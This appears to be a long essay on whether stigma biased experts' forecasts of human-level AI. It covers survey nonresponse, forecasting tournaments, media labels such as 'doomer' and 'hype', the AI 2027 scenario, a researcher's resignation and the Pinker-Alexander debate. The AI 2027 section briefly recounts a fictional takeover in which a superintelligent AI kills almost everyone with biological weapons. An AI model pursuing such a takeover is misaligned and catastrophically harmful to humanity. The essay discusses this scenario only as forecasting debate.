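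In a 2016 survey, AI researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to do every task in 30 years, but not to be able to replace AI researchers for 109 years. The figures for those who had been undergraduates in North America were 74 and 124 years. AI research is itself a task, so both groups contradicted themselves by decades. Some may have overrated the difficulty of their own work, but many had probably never thought about these questions together.

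The answers were so unstable that researchers were probably not hiding settled beliefs. Many respondents seem to have made up a date when the survey asked for one, and small hints in the question affected which date they chose. Stigma could also have affected the choice, since a researcher with no firm view may pick a date that sounds sensible. But it would have been one of several influences, at least one of which moved the answer by more than seventy years.

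### If people with short timelines don't answer

Suppose 100 researchers have forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 100 years, so the median is 50. If half of the 30 researchers with forecasts under 30 years stay silent, 85 people remain, with 15 below 30 years and 70 above. The middle of this group is 42.5 people from the bottom, or 27.5 people past the 30-year mark, so the median rises to 57.5 years.

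Silence on this scale would be a serious problem for a survey, but it lengthens the median by only 7.5 years, about a tenth of the gap between the two wordings. The median would rise to 65 years if all 30 of these researchers stayed silent, and to 55 years if only the ten people with short timelines did.

Silence has a much greater effect on the early end of the range. When everyone answers, a tenth of the group expects human-level AI within 10 years. If half of those with forecasts under 30 years stay silent, a tenth of the remaining group expects it within 17 years, and the share expecting it within 10 years falls to about 6%. Someone deciding whether to prepare for early arrival would therefore be misled more than someone who only wanted the median.

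There is little sign that people with short timelines avoided the surveys. Müller and Bostrom worried instead that sceptics would decline to take part, which would make the forecasts too short. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus did decline, telling them that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided and that even writing such a questionnaire was "a waste of time".

To check whether people who had not replied would have given different dates, Müller and Bostrom chose 28 of them at random and pressed them by personal email. Only three answered. The two from the most-cited group gave earlier dates than that group's median, and the one from the philosophy conference gave a much later date than the median for that conference. These answers can't settle the question, because three people are too few and they had already refused at least once.

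Their paper also describes two older surveys that allow a crude test of anonymity's effect. In 2009, 21 people at an AGI conference answered without anonymity, and their median date for a machine that could do Nobel-level research was 2045. In 2011, 35 people at a related conference answered anonymously and gave 2050 for human-level machine intelligence. If people had been hiding early dates, the anonymous date should have been earlier. But few people at an AGI conference would be ashamed of a short timeline, so the comparison is very weak evidence about the rest of the field.

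Researchers took more care over who answered the later surveys. In 2016, Grace and colleagues left the survey's subject out of the invitation so that people couldn't decide whether to take part based on their opinions about AGI. They then compared the careers of people who had and hadn't replied. Those who replied had fewer citations on average (2,741 against 4,528) and about two and a half fewer years in the field. Since neither citations nor seniority predicted a person's timeline, these differences should have had little effect on the forecasts.

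In 2023, researchers in industry were 61% as likely to reply as the average, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. Researchers who had studied in Asia gave dates 11 years earlier than the rest, so their underrepresentation made the combined forecast a little too long. If they were 40% of the people invited but 34% of those who replied, the error would be about eight months.

Missing forecasts at the two ends of the range can also cancel each other out. In the example, if half of the 30 people with forecasts above 70 years refuse to answer, as Dreyfus did, the median goes back to exactly 50 years.

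### Who enters the field, and what they learn to believe

If stigma kept people who expected AGI soon from becoming AI researchers, a survey of AI researchers would miss them and give a date that was too late, even if everyone surveyed responded.

The survey of 2012 and 2013 gives a rough idea of how much stigma could have lengthened forecasts by keeping people out of the field. The AGI attendees were the kind of people whom stigma might have kept out of ordinary AI departments, and their median forecast was ten years earlier than that of the most-cited authors. So even if AGI enthusiasts had made up the whole field, its median would have been about ten years earlier. Adding a few more of them would have moved it much less.

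Optimism also draws people into AI, since students who think intelligent machines are impossible will probably study something else. AI Impacts has argued that this makes experts' forecasts too early, perhaps by decades. This works against the effect of stigma, and nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which is larger.

It is harder to find out whether researchers came to sincerely believe in a late date because it was respectable. One approach is to look at researchers who trained where there was less stigma. The AI winters mainly affected American and British research, so researchers educated in China might have been less embarrassed to make bold forecasts. In the 2016 survey, Chinese respondents put human-level AI 28 years away, compared with 76 years for American respondents.

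Much of this very large difference was probably due to a more general optimism about automation, though someone who believes in the taboo could reasonably cite it. The researchers educated in Asia also expected machines to match surgeons sooner than the North Americans did, and to match shop assistants in 10 years rather than 20. The AI winters had not made it shameful to predict better retail robots, so stigma would not explain the gap for shop assistants.

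Another approach is to compare older researchers with younger ones. Researchers who lived through the AI winters should have absorbed more of the field's caution, and so given longer forecasts, than those who arrived after deep learning began to succeed. The 2016 survey found no such pattern. This is decent evidence that memories of the winters did not lengthen the forecasts, although older researchers could have passed their caution on to their students.

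The best evidence for a social effect is how forecasts changed between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The forecast date for machines doing every task moved 13 years earlier. But for the 32 specific tasks that appeared in both surveys, the average date moved only one year earlier, and the dates for 11 of them moved later. In the half of the sample that supplied dates, the forecast for publishable theorems hardly changed.

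If researchers had simply learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4 that AI was progressing faster, they should have changed their forecasts for specific tasks by more than they did. They mostly changed their forecasts for human-level AI, a subject that Hinton, Bengio and several hundred others had just made respectable. We would expect this pattern if researchers had been choosing their dates for human-level AI partly by what sounded sensible.

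The forecasts for specific tasks may also have changed less because most of those tasks were already expected in less than ten years, which left little room for their dates to move. Answers to vague questions about the distant future can change more easily from one year to the next. The date for full automation of labour, for example, moved by 48 years. A researcher might also have concluded from GPT-4 that one general method would work for everything, without being sure which tasks it would do first. Still, it is hard to attribute the 13-year fall in the general forecast entirely to technical evidence when the forecasts for specific tasks changed so little.

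### Forecasters with no reputation in AI

If stigma within AI made researchers' forecasts too long, people outside the field should have done better, because they had no reputation in it to lose. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity, including AI. They included experts in the relevant subjects and superforecasters, who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests, mostly about world politics.

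The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the tournament's forecasts with the first results. Participants predicted when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%.

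The superforecasters were also further out on three standard tests of language models:

| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the MATH test of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on the MMLU test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on the QuALITY test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
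| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI, but the superforecasters, who had no career in it, underestimated it more. They were also more doubtful about AGI, giving a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that it existed, compared with the experts' 9%.

The superforecasters were too optimistic about some new technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove about thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. The experts were even more overoptimistic on both questions. Forecasters can therefore be badly wrong about technology in either direction, even without stigma.

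Superforecasters may have got their ideas about AI from AI researchers, and so inherited any mistake that stigma caused in what those researchers said in public. But the superforecasters could see the experts' forecasts during the tournament and try to learn from them, and their own forecasts were still less accurate. Superforecasters also have a reputation that depends on being right, and a good way to be right about most questions is to assume that nothing dramatic will happen soon.

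That habit may explain much of the result. Across all 38 settled questions, individual forecasters failed to beat either a simple rule that extended the current trend or one that assumed no change.

The institute now runs a panel of more than 300 experts and 60 superforecasters that answers new questions every month. According to *Introducing LEAP*, in 2025 the experts gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous problems, each with a million-dollar prize. The most sceptical quarter of the experts gave it 30% or less. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven, so the event happened about 14 years before the deadline.

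The panel also allows comparisons between professions. If stigma had been especially strong in computer science, computer scientists should have given later dates than economists or policy researchers. The institute compared pairs of professions 408 times and found a statistically significant difference in 32 cases, where chance alone would produce about 20. This gives no support to the idea that computer scientists were still holding back in 2025. It doesn't show what a similar panel would have found in 2010, because the stigma had faded a good deal by 2025 and economists might have learned their views from computer scientists. Members of the public, who have no professional reputation at risk, expected less progress than the experts on 71% of the questions.

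In April and May 2026 the panel made forecasts directly about AGI, defined as an AI system that outperforms nine in ten professionals on nearly all their non-physical work, for at most five times what the people would cost. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts' median forecast was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the experts expected it in 2050 and the superforecasters in 2047.

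The 2050 date assumes that human-level AI will arrive this century. On that assumption, the experts put the chance of arrival at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. If the chance that it arrives this century is 80%, the overall chance reaches 50% when the experts' figure reaches 62.5% (since 62.5% of 80% is 50%), which is in roughly 2057.

The question also depends on a vote. A panellist who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks colleagues will take ten years to admit it should answer 2045. Reluctance can therefore lengthen this forecast even if every panellist answers honestly. The panel used a similar method to ask about a scenario of rapid progress by 2030. The institute first reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance. Readers pointed out that the experts had instead predicted that 23% of the panel would choose it as the closest match to reality, and the institute corrected its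 report.

The panel was too slow again on a question with a clear answer. The experts forecast the longest software task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that any model would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and their median forecast for December was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached three hours and six minutes. The experts had expected the trend to slow down just as it was speeding up, even though they had seen four years of surprises and were discussing a respectable subject.

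### Predictions that people publish

Researchers send surveys to everyone on a list, but books, interviews and articles contain only predictions that people wanted to make. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 published dates for human-level AI, going back to the 1950s. The most common forecast in any decade was that it would arrive in 15 to 25 years. They found no clear difference between expert and non-expert forecasts, or between recent forecasts and old ones that had already failed.

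If stigma had made researchers too afraid to say that AI was close, published forecasts should lean towards late dates. But AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys and concluded that the dates in the statements were somewhat earlier, though by less than ten years at the median. People who think AI will change everything in twenty years have more reason to write a book about it than people who expect nothing for a century, and editors and interviewers also prefer them.

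A taboo and this kind of selection can exist together. Most researchers could have kept quiet while a few enthusiasts and outsiders made nearly all the published forecasts. Those forecasts would then be too early, even though stigma had silenced many people. A reader who added ten years to correct for the enthusiasm could end up close to the survey forecasts and still be too late.

The boldest public predictions do tend to give dates that are too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows eleven of the AI predictions it considers loudest. By September it had settled five. The prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad came true. The other four were too early, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's that it would soon make radiologists obsolete.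 Because these five were chosen for their loudness, they are a poor guide to forecasts in general.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a wider range of forecasters against 18 months of progress and got a different result. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, and that experts had done better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted would happen in six months usually took between six and 18. Todd isn't a neutral judge, because he co-founded 80,000 Hours and argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but he also rates his own forecasts as too slow.

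### Erring on the side of least drama

In a parallel case, climate scientists may have been too cautious without anyone silencing them. In *Climate Change Prediction* (2013), the historians Keynyn Brysse and Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues compared scientists' projections with what later happened. They found that the scientists had underestimated changes more often than they had exaggerated them, although critics often accused climate scientists of alarmism. They called the tendency to underestimate "erring on the side of least drama".

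They attributed it mainly to the values of science. Scientists learn to be restrained, sceptical and unemotional, so they ask for more evidence before accepting an alarming result than before accepting a dull one. One of their examples was the West Antarctic ice sheet. In 2007 the United Nations' climate panel left rapid changes in ice flow out of its ranges for sea-level rise because researchers could not yet model them. This was defensible in a scientific report, but it treated an unknown danger rather as if it were zero.

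AI researchers may have done something similar, putting original mathematics decades away because they could not say how a program would come to do it. This habit explains the confidential surveys better than fear does, because a scientist who had it would give the same answer in private. It also fits the pattern of errors, since researchers were off by only a few years on a dull milestone, sorting a list, but by decades on a dramatic one, proving new theorems. However, the dramatic milestones were also the ones researchers expected later, and a forecast of forty years can more easily be off by twenty than a forecast of eight.

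The parallel with climate science has two weaknesses. Climate scientists write their assessments together and must agree on every line, which encourages caution, whereas each AI researcher filled in a form alone. Superforecasters, who don't have to follow the norms of any scientific field, also underestimated AI even more. This caution is also not quite a stigma, because although it biases how people weigh evidence, a strong enough argument can still overcome it.

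### How much of the error stigma could explain

Nobody knows how large the error in the main forecast is, so any estimate of how much of it stigma caused has to start from a guess about when human-level AI will arrive. If machines first do every task better and more cheaply than people in 2036, the 2016 forecast of 2061 was 25 years too late.

If half of the researchers with forecasts under 30 years were missing from the survey, as in the example, their absence would account for 7.5 years of the 25-year error, or 30%. If a quarter were missing, it would account for 3.75 years, or 15%. Both figures assume that no sceptics were missing, but at least one refused in writing to take part. Stigma would account for the whole ten-year gap between the AGI conference attendees and the most-cited authors, or 40% of the error, only if it was the sole reason the rest of the field didn't think like the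 attendees. If human-level AI arrived earlier than assumed, the error would be larger and these percentages smaller.

People missing from the sample probably explain between none and a fifth of the error. The rest must come from what researchers believed. Concern for respectability may have influenced some of those beliefs, and the best evidence for this is the sudden change in the general forecast in 2023. But researchers were about as wrong on mathematics, where an early date would have embarrassed hardly anyone, and superforecasters were more wrong than researchers. Most of the error probably came from the ordinary difficulty of foreseeing how quickly a new method would improve.

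## What the labels "hype", "doomer" and "alarmist" do in the media

When people publish an early date for human-level AI under their own names, journalists and commentators often respond with the label "hype", "doomer" or "alarmist". All three are accusations that leave open whether the forecast is correct. Confidential surveys can't show how named forecasters are treated.

A critic who calls a forecast hype is accusing the forecaster of a motive, usually to sell something. Calling the forecaster a "doomer" places them in a group, the people who think AI may cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and encourages the audience to judge the forecast by their opinion of that group. A critic who calls the forecaster "alarmist" is accusing them of spreading more fear than the evidence supports. This comes closest to a claim about evidence, but the critic has to decide how much fear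 is reasonable before using the word, which is usually what the two sides disagree about.

A forecaster's motive matters to a listener who has only the forecaster's word. Suppose the listener initially puts the chance of AGI within ten years at 20%. An impartial expert would predict it 90% of the time if it were coming and 20% of the time if it weren't, so the expert's prediction should raise the listener's estimate to 53%. A founder looking for investors might predict it 90% of the time if it were coming and 60% of the time if it weren't, so the founder's prediction should raise the estimate only to 27%. If the founder would predict AGI whatever the facts were, the estimate should stay at 20%.

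It doesn't fall below 20% in any of these cases. Proof that a forecaster is selling something is a reason to ignore their word, but it isn't evidence that AGI is far away. It also doesn't affect any data or arguments they offer, which the listener can check separately.

A label can still be fair once somebody has demonstrated the fault it refers to. It was fair to call Henry Markram's promise to simulate a human brain "hype", because many neuroscientists doubted it at the time and his project never managed it. "Alarmist" is fair for a Daily Mirror headline offering to reveal "exactly how long is left until terrifying end of humanity". The forecasters it was about had said that they could not confidently predict a year, as they pointed out in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. "Doomer" is harder to justify because it refers to membership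 of a group, which is not an error, though it might be fair for someone who predicts doom whatever the evidence shows.

### AI 2027

The AI Futures Project is a small non-profit in Berkeley. Its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about AI overtaking people. Kokotajlo's co-authors included Eli Lifland, who had a good forecasting record, and Scott Alexander, who helped turn the group's forecasts into a narrative.

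In the story, a company called OpenBrain builds AI that surpasses human programmers and then human AI researchers during 2027. Each system speeds up the research that produces the next one, and by late 2027 the company is making a year's worth of advances every week. In the darker of the two endings, a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone in 2030 with biological weapons.

The title *AI 2027* misled many readers about what its authors expected. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander explained that Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were working on the scenario. They kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely year, and because changing the story would have been annoying. The other authors, including Alexander, had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested treating the story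 as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning events would probably move more slowly.

The year a forecaster considers most likely for AGI can easily come before their median year. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 48% thinly over later years and "never". The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total first passes 50%. This forecaster thinks there is a 72% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of 2027.

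Lifland defended the choice to tell a single detailed story in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that it is also useful to work through a specific possibility, even an unlikely one. That is reasonable, but he and his co-authors did not always present the story that way. Kokotajlo told the *New York Times* that "we predict" fully autonomous AI, better than humans at everything, "by the end of 2027 or so". A reader of that interview could hardly have guessed that his median forecast was later.

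The interview appeared in a column by Kevin Roose, reprinted in The Star as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). Roose called some of the group's views extreme, citing Kokotajlo's estimate of a 70% chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. He also mentioned Kokotajlo's and Lifland's ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long warned about AI. But he gave a technical reason for his own doubts, which was that an AI better than people at coding might not pick up the other skills it needed. He also thought such forecasting was worth doing. Ali Farhadi, head of the Allen Institute for AI, told him that the forecast did not seem grounded in scientific evidence.

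Another *New York Times* columnist, Ross Douthat, welcomed Kokotajlo to his podcast as "herald of the apocalypse". Douthat said the report had given him about two hours of dark thoughts before he went back to worrying about tariffs and the new pope. The label was half a joke, and Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo at length.

Gary Marcus, whom AI researchers had once told to offer solutions instead of criticism, wrote one of the most detailed attacks on AI 2027. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, he praised the authors' credentials and their wish to make people prepare, but called the scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science". He added that such stories were practically marketing materials for OpenAI and Anthropic, because they made AGI seem imminent. His charge of hype was about the story's effects, and he thought the authors' cause was noble.

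Marcus's objections to the forecast itself don't depend on either label. He complained that it left out the field's long history of missed deadlines and never explained how each AI in the story improved on the last. The story relied on AI-generated training data, which works well in mathematics and coding because a computer can check the answers. Marcus doubted that such data would help with questions whose answers nobody can check, such as how a tariff will affect the world economy.

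Marcus also multiplied the probabilities of eight conditions that he thought the scenario needed. He gave each a 5% chance, which he considered generous, and got about four chances in 100 billion. The result depends almost entirely on the 5%. If each condition had a 70% chance once the earlier ones had been met, the answer would be about 6%. Any detailed story is also unlikely to come true exactly as written, so a tiny probability for this one is only weak evidence about whether AI will overtake people in some other way.

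Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own forecasts in February 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. They had predicted that AI would score 85% on a test of fixing software bugs by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded their forecast. Marcus had doubted that AI would be great at helping with AI research by the end of 2025, and they agreed that this ability was behind schedule.

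By then, newspapers had reported that the group was retreating. The Guardian's headline in early 2026 was that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. As the AI Futures Project complained, several articles compared the group's old most likely year with its new medians, which made the change look bigger than it was. Some also gave Kokotajlo's name to a date calculated with Lifland's assumptions. The group accepted part of the blame, because it had not reported its earlier medians very prominently. Its record of both men's median dates for AGI shows how much they had moved:

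| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Second half of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

Lifland recalls that in 2021 he generally assumed that people in AI safety were biased towards short timelines. The label "doomer" encourages the same assumption, which helped lead him to a forecast of 2060. The next year he concluded that he had badly underestimated AI's progress on two standard tests. The table also shows that in 2025, when progress seemed slower, both men moved their forecasts to later dates. This is evidence against calling either of them a doomer in the sense of someone who predicts the same thing whatever happens.

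These forecasters moved their timelines earlier again in 2026. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that all six authors thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless the industry deliberately slowed down. They meant AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

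Their main reason was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put this part of the story five months ahead of schedule. In August, even using their most aggressive model, they had estimated less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

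This new evidence was uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between a factor of 1.3 and a factor of 3. At the low end, if AI were still responsible for 80% of the speed-up, it would contribute a factor of only about 1.2. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who takes the dangers of AI very seriously, thought the update went in the right direction but too far. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were overreacting.

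Other journalists reported the new forecasts as ordinary news. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) told readers of Nextgov, a government technology news site, that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. Such a site probably would not have run that headline in 2015.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the long first stage of building a language model. In seven posts he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

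Several commentators questioned his standing. In *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, a post on the feminist newsletter Spitfire News, Tenbarge (2026) stressed that the researcher had reportedly worked at Anthropic for about six weeks, or at most a few months. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, an essay for the British magazine Prospect, Philip Ball found it odd that a "junior researcher" had set off such a panic. Reports such as TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) instead cited his three years at the two companies.

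Both descriptions can be true, and their relevance depends on which of Coxon's claims one is judging. A few weeks at Anthropic is not long to learn how responsibly its leaders behave, so it is fair to want confirmation of what he says about them. His short tenure matters much less for his claim about what AI researchers believe, because three years at two leading companies is plenty of time to hear colleagues talk. Neither the few weeks nor the three years is evidence about whether AI will kill anyone.

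Coxon's colleagues soon confirmed much of what he had said. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. After these replies, Coxon's rank was no longer a good reason to doubt that people at Anthropic held these beliefs.

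Critics also questioned the motives behind such warnings, which Tenbarge called a tried-and-true way for the industry to build hype and influence regulation. But Coxon was leaving the industry and accusing two of its leading companies of recklessness. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, reported for Axios that he had given up his equity. Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, added that his stock options were two months from vesting. Someone trying to profit from Anthropic's reputation would have waited for them to vest. He could still have wanted attention, a motive that is easy to suspect and very hard to disprove.

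In *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, Bolt (2026) wrote on the conservative site Townhall that the story had become "a lot more complicated". The article's keywords included "AI fearmongering", a version of the charge of alarmism.

Ball made a better argument than the one about rank when he complained that journalists had hardly questioned where the claims came from, because they assumed that the people who make a technology must know best. He described how Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC presenter Victoria Derbyshire that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", and she was so stunned that she only replied "Wow. Oh my god." A good interviewer would have asked Hinton how he got from current models to extinction. But Ball also wrote that the real counter-argument concerned the framing rather than the probabilities, and someone who wants to know whether to prepare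 for AGI by 2030 still needs the probabilities.

Intercept columnist Natasha Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, wrote about the AI executives who called for a slowdown in the days after Coxon's resignation. She raised the possibility that their talk was hype to attract investment. Whatever their motives, she argued, talk of extinction was a convenient way to avoid dealing with known harms, just as people were uniting against data centres and AI in classrooms.

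Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested part of this claim in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*. In three online experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, they showed participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate effects on society, or about its benefits, then asked how worried they were about various risks. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

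This is good evidence that readers can worry about both dangers. It doesn't cover newspaper front pages or parliamentary timetables, where one subject can push out another. Reading a few headlines in an experiment is also very different from following weeks of coverage. Lennard was mainly accusing powerful people of changing the subject, which they could try to do even if the public kept both dangers in mind.

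### Pinker and Alexander

The dispute between Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander began with a complaint about labels. On 20 September Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous", and challenged him to a public debate. He accused Pinker of making or repeating claims that people feared AI only because they were male, that their unconventional lifestyles made them untrustworthy, and that the public should laugh them out of the room.

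Steven Pinker mixed arguments with remarks about the people worried about AI. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he wrote that they start from a few assumptions and then add one dubious step after another. That is a real objection, because a long chain of doubtful steps is usually wrong. But he also wrote that they shared a "bad epistemic habit", and some members, with effective altruists who had moved on from preventing malaria to filling the galaxy with computers.

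In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined the debate because he thought such events reward clever put-downs and are a poor way to find the truth. He apologised for any unintended offence, said he admired Alexander, and denied ever calling him names. He still considered most "doomer scenarios" preposterous, but wrote that attacking an idea should not be confused with attacking a person. The distinction is sound, but "doomer" is a word for a person, so using it for ideas makes it harder to separate criticism of the ideas from criticism of the people who hold them.

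His main technical argument was that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. He thought people who fear superintelligence instead treat intelligence as a single quantity that can rise from animals to humans and on to an all-knowing machine.

Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answered that his case needed only a commonsense idea of intelligence. He argued that GPT-6 is smarter than GPT-3, that later models will be smarter still, and that at some point they will pass humans. He cited studies of rats and primates in which animals that did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and said the same was true of AI models. He wrote that progress would level off someday, but that nobody had a good reason to think it would do so just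 below human level.

He also reviewed Pinker's record. In 2022 the two had a long discussion about whether larger language models would keep improving. According to *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, Pinker's side was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while Alexander and Aaronson were more impressed by its abilities. In 2023 Pinker doubted that AI would improve exponentially and noted that it could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening had also been alive in the afternoon, a kind of question that current models answer easily.

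Alexander has the stronger argument here, since models have improved at nearly everything at once. Pinker's point about experiments is still a good reason to doubt that a superintelligent machine could quickly learn anything, but a machine can surpass people without knowing everything. Neither argument does much to settle when AGI will arrive, because Alexander's holds whether progress takes three years or thirty, and Pinker's is about what a superintelligent machine could do.

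Much of the exchange was about conduct. Alexander called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and explained that he had proposed the debate because duels were illegal. He planned to use his letter to answer Pinker's arguments, then attack his honour, and then consider whether they should debate, duel or look for common ground. He wanted Pinker to have to reconcile his words with his status as one of America's leading public intellectuals. A critic's standing matters because many people will hear a famous professor call a forecast preposterous and never read the forecast themselves.

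In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, his reply of 23 November, Pinker (2026) opened with the killing scene from *AI 2027* and remarked that 2027 was about six weeks away. He acknowledged that this was only the authors' most likely year, and that their median forecasts had been somewhat later. He also noted that Alexander had put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Hollis Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, quotes Pinker dismissing such numbers as "moods with decimal points".

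That phrase points to a real weakness, since nobody can check a single estimate of the chance of extinction. But forecasters can be scored on many smaller questions, as the tournaments and surveys have shown. Robbins observed that the two men agreed on a lot, including that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. Their quarrel was a sign that the subject was no longer taboo, because people enforcing a taboo would not write a 52-minute reply.

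### Penalties and attention

The labels spread quickly after Coxon's resignation. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Tyler Johnston (2026) used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the "woke left". All nine became much more common immediately after Coxon's posts.

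Johnston chose the accounts because they were promoting these attacks, so his figures show when the attacks increased but not what share of the whole discussion they made up. He was also arguing that people with ties to the AI industry were driving much of the backlash. Like "hype", that is a charge about motive, and neither charge shows that the people it targets are wrong.

According to Johnston, these accounts accused people who warn about AI of running a paid influence campaign to promote left-wing or globalist agendas, entrench the power of OpenAI and Anthropic, or mislead the public in some other way. A few commentators on the left dismissed fears about AI safety as industry hype. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) answered the charge of industry hype partly by citing a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. Over half of them saw at least a 10%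 chance of extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment.

Forecasters can also be dismissed whether they sound calm or frantic. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, a blog post written the day after the November update, Wennerberg (2026) suggests that people doubt the warnings because the researchers sound so calm. He argues that most people who believed they had a good chance of dying within a year would be frantic, not drawing charts. But a frantic researcher is easier to dismiss as an alarmist. The audience at a technology critic's book event had laughed when Wennerberg asked why campaigners against data centres had so little to do with people who feared extinction.

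The people who publish these forecasts still face ridicule and suspicion, but they also get enormous attention. Coxon's posts had 173 million views by late September, by Johnston's count. Johnston also cites polling by Blue Rose Research suggesting that AI's importance to the public rose more in one week than over the previous year. Vice President JD Vance said that he had read *AI 2027*. This attention doesn't show that the labels are harmless, because it went to forecasters whom the labels hadn't deterred.

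The attention can lead people to speak when they are less sure of their forecast. In the earlier example, a researcher gained 2 if right, lost 2 if wrong and lost 1 for raising the subject, and so spoke only when more than 75% sure. Suppose that speaking also brings attention worth 2, whether or not the forecast is right. The researcher now speaks when more than 25% sure, even though the labels do just as much harm as before. A colleague who expects no audience still speaks only when more than 75% sure. The public would then hear early dates mainly from people who expect an audience, and much less from obscure researchers who are just as confident in the same view.

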